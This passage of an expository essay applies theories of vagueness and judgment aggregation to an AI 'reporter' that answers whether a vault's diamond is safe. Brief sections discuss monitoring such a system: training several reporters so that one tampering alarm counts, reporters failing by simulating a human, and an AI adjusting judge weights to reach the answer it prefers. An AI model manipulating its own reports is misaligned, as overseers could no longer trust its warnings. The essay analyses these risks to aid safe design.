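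Because of such connections, no method can reliably calculate the status of a compound statement from the status of its parts. In the vault, "A or B" is supertrue, but "A or C" is indeterminate because judge 3 rejects both A and C. A, B and C are all indeterminate, so the difference can't come from their labels. Using degrees of truth doesn't solve this problem. On a common version of that approach, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, "Donald is bald and he is not bald" is half true if "Donald is bald" is half true. A reporter that uses supervaluation has to evaluate the whole statement on each translation before labeling it.

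The connections are useful to the owner. Suppose her insurance contract says that a diamond is the same diamond as long as its structure lasts. That settles A for the purposes of the contract, and since C holds exactly when A and B do, she knows that C then depends only on B. She can also rely on connections between cases. If a stone with 40% of its atoms replaced is a different diamond, then so is one with 60% replaced, whatever the correct limit is.

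However, some claims the panel agrees on are not connections of this kind. "A or B" holds only because the panel leaves out the admissible judge, mentioned earlier, who rejects both. If she joins, "A or B" becomes indeterminate, while "C exactly when A and B" is still supertrue because of what C means.

Leaving out admissible translations can turn indeterminate statements into supertrue or superfalse ones, but never the reverse. If people can choose how to understand "same" independently of how they understand "interference", all four combinations should count. A reporter that relied on a small sample of judges could call a statement about the vault true or false only because the sample left out judges who disagree.

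### True disjunctions without a true part

Still, with the original panel, the reporter says that "A or B" is true but that neither A nor B is true. This sounds wrong because we usually expect a true "or" statement to have a true part. Fine replies that this expectation confuses truth on one precise reading with truth on all of them. At least one part of "A or B" is true on each reading, but it need not be the same part on every reading.

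He compares this with ambiguity. Suppose John has gone to the river to fish, and someone says, "John went to the bank or he did not." The sentence is true whether "bank" means a river bank or a money bank, although each half is true on only one reading. The philosopher Michael Tye objects that a sentence need not be true as it stands just because it would be true however we made it unambiguous.

The problem is more striking when the reporter says that something exists. Imagine a different panel whose members all think of a diamond as matter, but disagree about how many of its atoms can be replaced before it stops being the original diamond. One puts the limit at half, another at three quarters and another at nine tenths. On each translation there is some atom whose replacement ended the original diamond, so the reporter says there was such an atom. If the owner asks which one it was, no answer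 is supertrue. Fine accepts this consequence and uses it to block the *sorites paradox*, in which a series of tiny changes, each apparently harmless, leads to an absurd conclusion.

Fine's reply shows that the results are consistent, but an owner who hears "A or B" may still assume that the reporter has evidence for one of them, or that she could find out which is true. The reporter can prevent both assumptions by adding that "Det(A) or Det(B)" is false. Fine suggests that people sometimes hear "A or B" as "clearly A or clearly B", which would explain why the original answer sounds wrong.

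### Reasoning from reports

Cobreros (2011) explains in *Supervaluationism and Classical Logic* that, without a word like "determinately", exactly the same conclusions follow from a set of premises as in classical logic. Once we add the word, some familiar ways of reasoning can fail. Suppose an argument is valid when its conclusion is supertrue whenever its premises are. The argument from A to Det(A) is then valid, because if A is true on every translation, so is Det(A). The failures arise when we use this argument inside a longer piece of reasoning.

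- *Conditional proof* says that if q follows from p, then "if p then q" is a logical truth. But "if A then Det(A)" is false for judges 1 and 2, who accept A and know that it is not determinate.
- *Contraposition* says that if q follows from p, then "not p" follows from "not q". But "not Det(A)" is supertrue in the vault, while "not A" is only indeterminate.
- *Argument by cases* fails as well. "Det(A) or Det(not A)" follows from A, and it also follows from "not A". The statement "A or not A" is supertrue, but "Det(A) or Det(not A)" is false.

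The last failure could easily mislead the owner. She might think that the diamond is either the same one or a different one, that the reporter will say so in either case, and that she will therefore get a definite answer.

Williams argues that supervaluation does not really change the rules of logic. To test whether one statement follows logically from another, we usually vary the meanings of all words except logical ones such as "and". He sees no good reason to treat "determinately" as a logical word. If its meaning can vary too, A can be supertrue when Det(A) isn't, so the argument from A to Det(A) isn't valid. He adds that standard logic already has similar failures with formulas that contain a variable, such as "x is male". On a common definition, such a formula is true if it is true whatever x stands for, so "everything is male" follows from "x is male", but "if x is male, then everything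 is male" isn't a logical truth.

This reply doesn't help much in the vault, where "determinately" has a fixed meaning. The failures can also occur without that word. Delia Graff Fara found them in reasoning that depends on background facts as well as logical form, and Williamson (2018) extends her result in *Supervaluationism and good reasoning*. In the vault, for example, A is supertrue only if most of the original atoms are still in the stone, because judge 3 would otherwise reject A. The owner can therefore infer from a report of A that most of the atoms are still there. But if she learns that they are gone, she can't infer that the stone is a different diamond, because judges 1 and 2 say it is the same one.

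The owner can avoid all these errors by writing down Det(p) when the reporter says that p is true, and then reasoning classically on each translation separately. From Det(A) she can conclude that most of the atoms are still there, and if they are not, she can conclude that Det(A) is false. Fine's own correction to conditional proof has the same effect. Under it, if q follows from p, the logical truth is "if Det(p) then q".

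### Is supertruth truth?

We ordinarily accept that "snow is white" is true exactly when snow is white. The logician Alfred Tarski required any definition of truth to satisfy this principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how Timothy Williamson uses it against supervaluation. Supervaluationists accept "A or not A", which by Tarski's principle implies that either "A" is true or "not A" is true. If "true" means "supertrue", then A is either supertrue or superfalse, but in the vault example it is neither. So supertruth doesn't obey the principle. The argument for epistemicism in the previous section uses the same principle to derive a contradiction from the claim that A is neither true nor false. In *On 'The Denial of Bivalence is Absurd'*, Pelletier and Stainton (2003) examine that argument and conclude that its logic is inadequate.

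Fine answers by distinguishing two notions of truth. One obeys Tarski's principle and is as vague as the sentence it applies to, so "'A' is true" is correct for judge 1 and incorrect for judge 3. The other is the ordinary notion, which Fine defines as being definitely true in the first sense. A reporter that answers "true" uses the second notion. *Supervaluationism without Gaps* (2013) defends a different version of the theory, which does not require gaps between truth and falsehood. A reporter can remain neutral between the two versions by calling A "indeterminate" without adding that A is neither true nor false.

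The choice matters less for D. Suppose the evidence reading is right, and one translation is correct but nobody can identify it. As long as this translation is on the panel, every supertrue statement is true and every superfalse one is false. An epistemicist could therefore accept the reporter's answers about D and about "C exactly when A and B". She would object only to the answer "indeterminate", since she thinks A has an answer that nobody knows.

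### When it is unclear which judges count

Supervaluation is very sensitive to who is on the panel, because adding one dissenting judge makes a supertrue statement indeterminate. It can also be unclear whether a judge is admissible. This is called *higher-order vagueness*, where there are borderline cases of "borderline case", just as it is unclear exactly when twilight begins.

Suppose usage were less settled, and many jewellers refused to call a laboratory-grown stone a diamond. Judge M agrees with them and rejects D because nobody mined the new atoms. Judges 1 and 3 think M is inadmissible because M breaks with settled use, but judge 2 thinks M is admissible. Judges 1, 2 and 3 all accept D, but Det(D) is true for judges 1 and 3 and false for judge 2.

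Cobreros (2013), in *Vagueness*, describes a way to model this. Each translation has its own list of translations that are reasonable relative to it, and Det(p) is true on a translation if p is true on every translation in its list. The lists can differ: judge 1's list contains judge 2 but not M, while judge 2's list contains M. Det(D) is then indeterminate, and so is whether D is supertrue.

The reporter can still give an accurate answer: "Every judge who clearly counts says there is a diamond on the pedestal, but it is unclear whether a judge who disagrees should count too." If it has to choose one label, it can follow one of two simple policies.

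- The cautious policy is to admit anyone whom some admissible judge admits. D is then indeterminate. But M may admit someone with a stranger view, who admits someone stranger still, and eventually almost nothing would be supertrue.
- The other policy is to admit only people whom all the core judges admit. D is then true, at the risk of ignoring a legitimate use of the word.

The cautious policy is dangerous if it leads a reporter to call plain cases of theft indeterminate, because that reporter would be useless as an alarm. The settled cases have to limit the panel's growth. In less important cases, the two-part answer is better than either label. Fine thinks we have no intuitions beyond the second or third order of vagueness, so there would be little point in giving the owner a longer series of qualifications.

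Higher-order vagueness also leads to a paradox, which Cobreros credits to Fara. Supervaluationists explain the lack of a sharp boundary by saying that indeterminate cases lie between the stones that are determinately the original diamond and those that are determinately not. The determinate cases seem to lack a sharp boundary too, so the same explanation requires further indeterminate cases there, and so on at every level.

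A stone with three parts is enough to show the problem. Let S₀, S₁, S₂ and S₃ say that the stone is still the original after zero, one, two and three replacements. Suppose S₀ is clearly true and S₃ is clearly false. Since S₃ is determinately false, the first buffer implies that S₂ is not determinately true. If we can always infer from a statement that it is determinately true, then it is determinate that S₂ is not determinately true. The next buffer then implies that Det(Det(S₁)) is false, and the one after that implies that Det(Det(Det(S₀))) is false. But S₀ is clearly true, so Det(Det(Det(S₀))) should be true.

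With 10²² atoms the argument takes more steps but works in the same way. It relies on the inference from p to Det(p), which also caused the trouble with conditional proof. Cobreros argues that giving up this inference is not enough, because the problem returns if the buffers themselves hold determinately at every level, an assumption he finds compelling.

A reporter with a fixed set of labels must have sharp boundaries, whatever the right response is in philosophy. If the owner asked about the diamond after each atom was replaced, the answer would first stop being "true" at some particular atom. Which atom that was would be partly arbitrary, so the owner shouldn't treat it as a discovery about diamonds.

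Fine has since changed his mind about borderline cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his 2020 view, we must suspend judgment somewhere in a gradual series, but there is no particular case about which we must suspend it. This is a serious challenge to a reporter that calls individual stages of the replacement indeterminate. It has less force once all the atoms have been replaced, when the disagreement is about whether matter or structure counts. That disagreement is more like the question of whether cutting off one head of a two-headed man decapitates him. The encyclopedia mentions such cases as a possible gap in Fine's new account.

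### Truth on one translation

Subvaluationism, which Dominic Hyde first applied to vagueness in 1997, uses the same translations but counts a statement as true if it is true on at least one admissible translation, and false if it is false on at least one. A is therefore both true and false, so a reporter could correctly answer "yes" because of judges 1 and 2, or "no" because of judge 3.

Cobreros explains why this doesn't allow every contradiction. "A" and "not A" are each true on some translation, but "A and not A" is true on none, so the reporter may assert each separately but never their conjunction. For the same reason, ordinary inferences can fail. Judge 3 accepts "if A, the pedestal is empty" because he thinks A is false, which in classical logic is enough to make the conditional true. Judge 1 accepts A. Both statements are true by the subvaluationist's rule, but if the owner infers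 from them that the pedestal is empty, she is wrong on every translation.

In its favour, subvaluationism treats both sides of a borderline question alike without forcing the speaker to be silent, and some experiments suggest that people are about as willing to call a borderline case "both" as "neither". Hyde (2010), in *The prospects of a paraconsistent response to vagueness*, argues that it departs from classical logic to the same degree as supervaluation, although he thinks neither gives an adequate account of vagueness. Odrowąż-Sypniewska, in *Heaps and Gluts*, argues that subvaluationism shares the main shortcomings of supervaluation and that its solution to the sorites paradox is unsatisfactory.

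A statement is neither supertrue nor superfalse exactly when subvaluationism counts it as both true and false, and Fine suggests that the dispute between the two theories may be purely verbal. But the difference matters for a reporter that gives one answer at a time. Under subvaluationism, it could tell the owner that this is the same diamond and her insurer that it is a different one, and both answers would be correct. It could even choose whichever answer each of them wanted to hear. Under supervaluationism, neither answer is correct, and the reporter has to tell both of them that the question is indeterminate.

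## Aggregating the judges' verdicts

Under supervaluation, one dissenting judge in a million has the same effect as an even split. Aggregation takes into account how many judges are on each side. A fixed procedure turns their verdicts into a single answer, so the owner should always get a yes or a no. The obvious procedure is a majority vote on each statement.

| Statement | Yes | No | Majority |
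|---|---|---|---|
| A: same diamond | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| B: no interference | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| C: our diamond kept safe | 1 | 2 | No |
| D: a diamond is there | 3 | 0 | Yes |

The reporter contradicts itself, because C holds exactly when A and B both hold. Each judge's own answers are consistent, but judges 1 and 2 form the majority for A, judges 1 and 3 form the majority for B, and only judge 1 accepts both, so the majority rejects C. An owner would call the police after asking about C but go home after asking about A and B.

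The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager found the same pattern in courts. In their example, a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and he breached it. Two of three judges find that there was a contract and two find that there was a breach, but only one finds both, so a majority rejects liability. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) points out that the problem can arise in any setting where three or more people judge three or more connected statements.

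### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit prove that many other voting rules fail in the same way. They consider any rule that combines the judges' sets of yes-or-no verdicts into one collective set, and they place three conditions on it.

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of verdicts, as long as each judge's own verdicts are rational.
- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if the judges exchange their sets of verdicts.
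- *Systematicity*: the collective answer on a statement depends only on which judges accept that statement, and it does so in the same way for every statement.

The collective verdicts must also be complete, consistent and deductively closed. They must include each statement or its negation, never include both, and include whatever follows from the rest. No rule meets all these requirements when there are at least two judges and the statements include A, B, "A and B" and the negation of "A and B", where A and B are independent.

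The vault example alone shows why. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that whether the rule accepts a statement depends only on how many judges accept it. Two judges accept each of A, B and "not C", so the rule must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, the result is inconsistent, because A and B together imply C. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "not A", "not B" and C, which is also inconsistent, because C implies A.

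The argument extends to any larger odd panel. We can add judges in pairs, one who accepts A, B and C and one who rejects all three. Each pair adds one vote to each of A, B and "not C", so their totals stay equal. On an even panel, C and "not C" can have equal support, and a rule that depends only on vote totals must then accept both or neither.

Relaxing systematicity a little doesn't help, though it is the easiest condition to doubt, since there may be good reason to treat C differently from A and B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a later theorem by Dietrich and List, which lets the rule differ between statements as long as the panel's verdict on each statement depends only on the judges' verdicts on that statement. If the panel must also adopt unanimous verdicts, the only possible rule is a dictatorship, in which the panel always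 adopts the same judge's verdicts. That would take us back to the standard with a single idealized judge.

Another option is to give up universal domain, because some panels never produce a contradiction. Suppose an odd number of judges can stand in a line so that, for every statement, all who accept it are on one side and all who reject it are on the other. The middle judge is then always in the majority, so the majority's answers are as consistent as hers. For example, a panel could line up from strictest to most lenient if its members disagreed only about how many atoms a diamond can lose. Judges 1, 2 and 3 can't line up this way. Judge 3 alone rejects A, judge 2 alone rejects B, and judge 1 alone accepts C, so all three would have to stand at an end of the line.

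A third option is to give up completeness and answer only when a large majority agrees. For A, B and C, the threshold has to be more than two thirds. If A, B and "not C" each had that much support, fewer than a third of the judges would reject each one, so at least one judge would have to accept all three, which no consistent judge can do. List and Pettit report that, in general, a threshold above (k − 1)/k prevents contradictions among k statements. With three judges, a threshold above two thirds means unanimity, so the reporter would answer only D.

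### Premises, conclusions and the order of voting

Courts have two familiar ways to avoid the contradiction. Under *premise-based* voting, the judges vote on A and B, and the reporter works out C from the results. A and B pass, so the answer on C is yes, although two of the three judges reject C.

This procedure can even overrule a unanimous panel. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will do it only if the danger is serious, the device works and the cost is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the plan, but every condition passes by two votes to one. If "kept safe" had three conditions and the judges split in this way, the reporter would report that the diamond was safe when every judge said it was not, which is a serious fault in a component meant to warn people. Under supervaluation,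 the same report would be superfalse.

Under *conclusion-based* voting, the judges vote only on C, and the answer is no. The procedure gives no answer on A or B. The reporter can add that at least one of them is false, but it can't tell the owner whether she has a different stone or whether someone interfered with the vault.

Choosing between these procedures requires deciding which statements are the premises. List and Pettit argue that nothing independent marks a statement as a premise, and that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. One owner may use her views on A and B to decide whether her diamond was safe. Another may find it easier to judge first whether her diamond was safe, and then revise her view of A or B to fit.

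More generally, the judges could vote on the statements in a fixed order, with earlier answers limiting later ones. If they vote on A and B first, they get judge 1's answers. If they vote on C and then A, they reject C and accept A, so B must be false, which gives judge 2's answers. If they vote on C and then B, they get judge 3's answers. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose which judge's answers the group adopts.

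### Distance-based rules

Pigozzi (2006), in *Belief merging and the discursive dilemma*, rejects both premise-based and conclusion-based voting. She instead adapts a method from artificial intelligence for merging databases that conflict. It considers only consistent sets of answers and selects the one closest to the judges' verdicts as a whole, so the result can't be a contradiction. The theorems don't apply to it because the answer on one statement can depend on the verdicts on others.

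The simplest measure is the *Hamming distance*, the number of statements on which two sets of answers differ. There are four consistent ways to answer A, B and C.

| Answers on A, B, C | Distance to judge 1 | Distance to judge 2 | Distance to judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

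The rule excludes only the set of answers that none of the three judges holds. The judges' own sets tie, so choosing among them requires a tie-breaking rule. Another version of the method minimises the largest distance to any judge, so that no judge is too dissatisfied, but it produces the same tie.

Changing the measure breaks the tie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duddy and Piggins argue that Hamming distance counts some disagreements twice. Judges 1 and 2 disagree about C only because they disagree about B, so the distance between them should be 1. Duddy and Piggins propose counting the smallest number of logically coherent changes needed to turn one set of answers into the other. On this measure, judge 1's answers have a total distance of 2, compared with 3 for each of the other judges, so the reporter says yes to everything.

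The wording of the questions can matter too. Suppose the owner asks A twice, the second time as "Do I still have my original stone?" With Hamming distance, the totals become 5 for judge 1's answers, 5 for judge 2's and 6 for judge 3's. The repeated question rules out judge 3's answers, so the reporter can now say that it is the same diamond.

Some versions of the method can also produce an answer that nobody holds. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Konieczny and Pino Pérez, one financial expert expects four shares to rise and another expects all four to fall. A rule that spreads the disagreement evenly gives the answer that two will rise and two will fall, which neither expert believes. Similarly, a compromise between translations might not match any admissible translation. The rule could consider only sets of answers that some judge gives, but in the vault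 example, those are the three sets that tie.

| Procedure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each statement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Premise-based | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conclusion-based | No answer | No answer | No |
| Vote on C, then A | Yes | No | No |
| Vote on C, then B | No | Yes | No |
| Hamming distance | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Fewest coherent changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The judges' verdicts are the same in every row, so the reporter's answer to the owner about whether her diamond was safe depends partly on the procedure its designer chose.

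### Shares and probabilities

The reporter could instead give the share of the panel that accepts each statement: 2/3 for A, 2/3 for B, 1/3 for C and 1 for D. These numbers can't conflict, because each is the probability that a randomly drawn judge accepts the statement. For example, every judge accepts "A or B", so the share for "A and B" should be 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3, which is the share for C. The contradiction returns only if the owner treats every share above one half as a yes.

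On the constitutive reading, the 2/3 is only the share of judges who say she has the same diamond, though she may be tempted to read it as the probability that she does.

If the verdicts are evidence of a hidden fact, they do support a probability, but it need not be 2/3. Suppose A is as likely to be true as false before anyone hears from the judges, and each judge independently has a probability p of being right, whether A is true or false. Each verdict for A multiplies the odds on A by p/(1 − p), and each verdict against divides them by the same factor. Two verdicts for A and one against therefore leave odds of p/(1 − p), so the probability of A is p, which is 60% if the judges are right 60% of the time and 90% if they are right 90% of the time. If 300 judges with 60% reliability split 200 to 100, the share for A is still 2/3, but the odds on A are 1.5¹⁰⁰ to 1, which is close to certainty.

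### When a majority is likely to be right

In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet showed when majority voting is a good way to find the truth. His jury theorem requires that each voter have the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and that voters be right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group (for odd sizes) and approaches 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of 3, 75% in a group of 11 and 98% in a group of 101.

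This is a good argument for counting the votes of people who are still learning the predictor's ontology. Suppose 11 of them have worked separately on whether the voltage pulses corrupted the camera. The question has a correct answer, and their mistakes may be largely independent.

Idealized judges fit the theorem much less well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, language or methods. The judges have all studied the same predictor and learned what "the same diamond" means from the same past uses of the phrase. Adding a judge adds another interpretation of this evidence but no new evidence.

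If we treat the shared influences as given, the judges' remaining errors may be independent. But then we can no longer assume that each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, because some shared influences are misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann's version of the theorem allows for this. Suppose 70% of the possible courses of study make each judge 60% likely to be right, and the other 30% make each judge only 40% likely. Larger panels still do better, but the majority verdict of even an enormous panel will be right only about 70% of the time.

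Christiano and colleagues reject majority voting in a related setting, when they discuss how they would protect a powerful AI system if they had to act with little preparation. They would train many reporters by different methods and treat a plan as dangerous if even one reported tampering. Reporters that fail will probably all fail by simulating a human, so many reassuring answers are weak evidence that a plan is safe. They add that this approach fails if training rewards any reporter for raising alarms or for being different for its own sake.

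Condorcet's theorem also requires a correct answer that does not depend on who votes, how they deliberate or how their votes are counted. On the constitutive reading, there is no such answer for the majority to find. Past use of "the same diamond" could in principle provide one, because a fact that people created before the vote would be enough. But the judges disagree about A because past use seems to leave it open.

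If there is an independent fact, we also have a reason to prefer one voting procedure to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, premise-based voting is, roughly speaking, more likely to get C right if the judges are mainly good at judging A and B, and conclusion-based voting is more likely to if they are mainly good at judging C itself. To choose between them in the vault, we would have to know which kind of question idealized judges are good at, and they have no record on contested questions for us to check.

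### Who is on the panel

Suppose two more judges join the panel, and both use the same translation as judge 3. A now fails by 3 to 2, B passes by 4 to 1 and C fails by 4 to 1. The contradiction has disappeared and the panel's answers are now judge 3's, although nothing about the stone has changed and nobody has offered a new argument. Rules that minimise total distance behave similarly, since enough copies of any view will make it the group's view. The copies don't affect supervaluation, which depends only on which translations are on the panel.

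Idealized judges are hypothetical, so someone has to decide how many of each there are, whereas in an election we can find out how many people hold each view. Counting each translation once would remove the copies of judge 3, but it wouldn't solve the problem. Judges 1 and 2 have the same view of diamonds and differ only about interference, which has no bearing on A. If we counted views about diamonds instead of whole translations, the vote on A would be 1 to 1.

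The original panel of three left out one admissible judge, who rejects A, B and C. If she joins, A and B each tie 2 to 2 and C fails 3 to 1, so A and B had majorities only because she was missing.

### Weights

We could give the judges different weights instead of deciding how many copies of each to include. On the evidence reading, the natural weight for a judge who is right with probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because her verdict changes the odds on A by that factor. If judge 3 is right 90% of the time and the other two are right 60% of the time, the odds on A are 1.5 × 1.5 ÷ 9, or 1 to 4. The probability of A is then 20%, even though two of the three judges accept it.

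Nobody can measure these reliabilities. We would normally check the judges' past answers in cases where we know the truth, but admissible judges agree on all those cases, so they would all get the same score.

Weighting the judges' verdicts doesn't prevent contradictions either. Suppose the weights add up to 1 and no judge has half or more. Then any two judges outweigh the third, so A passes with the support of judges 1 and 2, B passes with the support of judges 1 and 3, and C fails because only judge 1 accepts it. The contradiction goes away only if one judge has more than half the weight, and then that judge decides everything.

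On the constitutive reading, the weights express whose use of the word should matter, and each candidate for setting them has a drawback. An owner who set them would in effect choose the answer to her own question. The system's developers would impose their own idea of "safe" on every owner. Letting the AI set them would be most dangerous, because it could adjust them to get the answer it preferred. A contract or a court could set the weights, but only for its own purposes.

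Political philosophers disagree about the similar question of whether more competent citizens should rule. David Estlund accepts that some citizens may be more competent than others, but he opposes rule by the competent because nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. The same argument would favour weighting the judges equally. Even with equal weights, someone must decide which judges to count.

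### Averaging over versions of oneself

A proposal that Christiano and colleagues developed for questions about values suggests a rule for membership. A person hands the evaluation of the distant future to a later version of herself, who hands it to a still later one, and so on. The AI then acts on its prediction of what the last of them would want. The danger is that someone could influence one of these later selves without her noticing.

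In their example, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to make as many paperclips as possible chooses a ten-second advertisement. A person watches it, and five years later she decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. She can look back over those five years and find nothing wrong. But she might have seen many other advertisements instead, and beforehand she had no strong preference about which one she saw. Almost all the versions of her who saw a different one think that a future full of paperclips would be bad.

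The proposal is to average over all the possible worlds that looked equally good to the judge beforehand. She doesn't need to understand how the manipulation worked, or even know that it happened. The method relies on such manipulation being rare unless someone selects for it, so that manipulated versions are a tiny minority.

In the vault case, the panel would consist of versions of the owner who had learned the predictor's ontology in ways she would have found equally acceptable in advance. This would help against a dishonest teacher. If one course of lessons in a thousand led her to call a plain theft borderline, the other 999 versions would outvote that one. The panel would help less with A. The owner has no reason to care whether she reads about gem fraud or crystals first, so the panel would include versions who had read them in either order. If 60% of them ended up with the structure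 view, that figure would reflect the available reading lists, and she would learn little from it about the diamond.

The proposal also requires the AI to report what the owner would have concluded in worlds that never happened, and Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether that is reasonable to ask. They also acknowledge that the scheme raises questions about how to aggregate the views of different possible delegates, which they think can be resolved, though not straightforwardly.

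They themselves raise a more basic difficulty. Suppose people can reason well only in the kind of atmosphere they are adapted to, and that in a slightly different one they go mad so gradually that an outside observer never notices. An AI that considers many possible atmospheres will find that the normal one is unusual and that people in most of the others reach mad conclusions, so the average favours those conclusions. In the advertisement case, 999 of 1,000 versions might be right, while in the atmosphere case only one might be. Both votes split 999 to 1, so the two cases can be distinguished only by the cause of the disagreement.

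Christiano and colleagues would therefore accept the average unless other arguments override it. One such argument is that a particular situation is closest to the conditions in which people have always lived, and so is most likely to lead to good reasoning. They would not favour a situation just because it would have come about by default, since the default might include someone else's manipulation. In effect, this gives more weight to versions of a person who live in familiar conditions. That is sensible advice about air, but it offers little guidance on choosing idealized judges, because nobody has ever lived in conditions much like those of a person who has fully learned an alien ontology.

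## Answering only where the judges agree

The weights, the copies of judges and the order of voting make no difference when every judge gives the same answer. Under the consensus rule, the reporter answers "yes" if every judge on the panel accepts a statement, "no" if every judge rejects it, and otherwise abstains. In the vault, the reporter answers "yes" to D (a diamond is on the pedestal) and abstains on A, B and C.

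*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (2016) contains an early formal version of the rule, for a system that learns to turn sentences into logical formulas. The system answers only if every mapping that fits its training examples gives the same output, and otherwise it returns "don't know". On GeoQuery, a standard test for this task, every answer it gave was correct, even though the data did not fit the method's assumptions. The method has to limit which mappings are admissible, just as a panel has to limit which judges are, because otherwise every new sentence would have at least one mapping that disagreed with the rest.

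### Silence and indeterminacy

A consensus reporter says "yes" to exactly the supertrue statements and "no" to exactly the superfalse ones, so it agrees with a supervaluationist reporter about D but differs on A. The supervaluationist reporter claims that A is indeterminate, which an epistemicist would say is false. The consensus reporter makes no claim about A, which is compatible both with judge 3 being right about a hidden fact and with there being no fact at all. An owner who hears "indeterminate" has a reason to stop investigating that silence doesn't provide.

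But silence can also mislead her, because she may think the predictor doesn't know what happened to the stone. The reporter should therefore give a probability when the facts are uncertain, and abstain only when the judges disagree. It can also explain its silence by saying "the judges disagree about A", a statement all three judges accept. That explanation leaves open whether A has an answer.

### The price of unanimity

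Larger panels are unanimous less often. Suppose each question has a verdict that nearly every judge would give, and each judge departs from it 2% of the time, independently of the others. Three judges are then unanimous in about 94% of cases (0.98³), 50 judges in about 36% (0.98⁵⁰), and 200 judges in less than 2%.

Assuming that judges depart independently probably makes these figures too pessimistic. Idealized judges don't make careless mistakes, so their departures should mostly concern questions that past use leaves open. If every judge departs half the time on the same 4% of questions and never on the rest, each judge's overall rate is still 2%, but the panel is unanimous on at least 96% of questions.

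A *quorum* is a weaker requirement: the reporter answers if at least a certain share of the judges agree. Two thirds is too low for the vault, because A, B and "not C" each have that much support, so the reporter's answers would contradict each other, as they do under majority voting.

A quorum of 48 out of 50 looks much safer. If departures are independent, it raises the share of questions answered from 36% to 92%. By the threshold List and Pettit report, it also prevents contradictions among fewer than 25 statements.

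The owner can easily ask about more statements than that. Suppose we divide the replacement of the atoms into 25 stages and ask 50 judges who all think of a diamond as matter. For each stage, a different pair of judges thinks the original diamond ceased to exist during that stage. The other 48 deny this, so the reporter denies it for every stage. But all 50 judges agree that the owner had the original diamond at the start and does not have it at the end, so the reporter says this too and reproduces the sorites paradox. Requiring unanimity prevents this however many questions the owner asks, because each consistent judge accepts every answer the reporter gives.

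### Agreement by discussion

The judges could reduce the number of silences by talking to one another. In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each person starts with a probability and assigns a weight to everyone in the group, including herself. She then replaces her probability with the weighted average, and the group repeats the process:

p(t + 1) = W p(t).

Here p(t) lists everyone's probabilities after t rounds, and each row of W contains one person's weights, which add up to 1. Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner later argued that rational people should reach consensus in this way. On their view, someone who respects a colleague's opinion but refuses to move towards it in effect gives it no weight.

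Suppose judges 1 and 2 start with a probability of 1 for A, and judge 3 starts with 0. Each gives a weight of 1/2 to their own view and 1/4 to each of the others'. After one round, their probabilities are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. After two, they are about 0.69, 0.69 and 0.63, and they eventually converge on 2/3. The judges now agree, but they have learned nothing about the stone, and no admissible translation gives 2/3 as the answer. If judge 3 instead puts all his weight on his own view, while the others give him 10% each, all three converge on 0, and the reporter would announce a unanimous "no" because judge 3 never changes his view.

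In 1976, the game theorist Robert Aumann proved a theorem about when people must agree. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities and then learn different things. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on, then those probabilities must be equal. The theorem is about events, and the judges already agree on every event in the vault, so it does not show that they would agree on anything else.

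*Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (Halpern and Kets, 2012) shows that the result fails for sentences that people interpret differently. Its simplest example has only one possible state of the world and a sentence that is true on one person's interpretation and false on the other's. The two people have the same prior probabilities and understand each other perfectly, yet they commonly believe that they disagree. Judges 1 and 3 are in this position with A.

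A weaker version of the theorem still holds. Halpern and Kets show that if two people interpret a sentence differently only in states whose total prior probability is at most ε, their commonly known probabilities for it can differ by at most ε. Before anything happens in the vault, replacing all the atoms may seem so unlikely that judges 1 and 3 give almost the same probability to "the owner will have the same diamond next year". Once they both know that the atoms have been replaced, only the states in which they interpret the phrase differently remain, and the limit no longer keeps their probabilities close.

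An epistemicist might apply the original theorem to a fact about English, such as whether "the same diamond" refers to structure. If there is such a fact, judges with the same priors who know each other's views should give it the same probability. But they might agree on 60%, which still wouldn't give the reporter a yes or a no.

Pressure to agree can also hide disagreement. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied a medical question-answering system in which a small language model produces eight answers to each question. If they differ, the system retrieves relevant documents and the model answers again, for up to eight rounds. From the second round on, the prompt includes a request for responses "towards lower entropy", which amounts to a request for agreement. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, 13.4% of the answers that were unanimous in the first round were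 wrong, compared with 58.2% of those that became unanimous only in the fourth.

Harder questions take longer, so these figures don't show that the extra rounds made the answers worse, but they do show that a unanimous final vote can hide weak agreement. Wang and colleagues treat an alternative answer that keeps a supporter in every round as a sign of real ambiguity, and a minority that keeps changing as noise. They also challenged answers that were unanimous from the start by giving the model documents that supported other answers. Across three benchmarks, the majority changed its answer in only 3.3% to 5.5% of cases when the original was right and in 14.0% to 26.5% when it was wrong, so most of the wrong answers remained.

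It would be safer to record each judge's verdict before any discussion and to ask for a reason whenever a judge changes her mind. Noticing a new fact is a good reason, although idealized judges should already have noticed every relevant fact. Judges who change their verdicts only to reach agreement are like the club officers who settle on a name for their boat. Their agreement may give "the same diamond" a clearer meaning for the future, but the owner asked her question before they agreed.

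### Ambiguity as a warning

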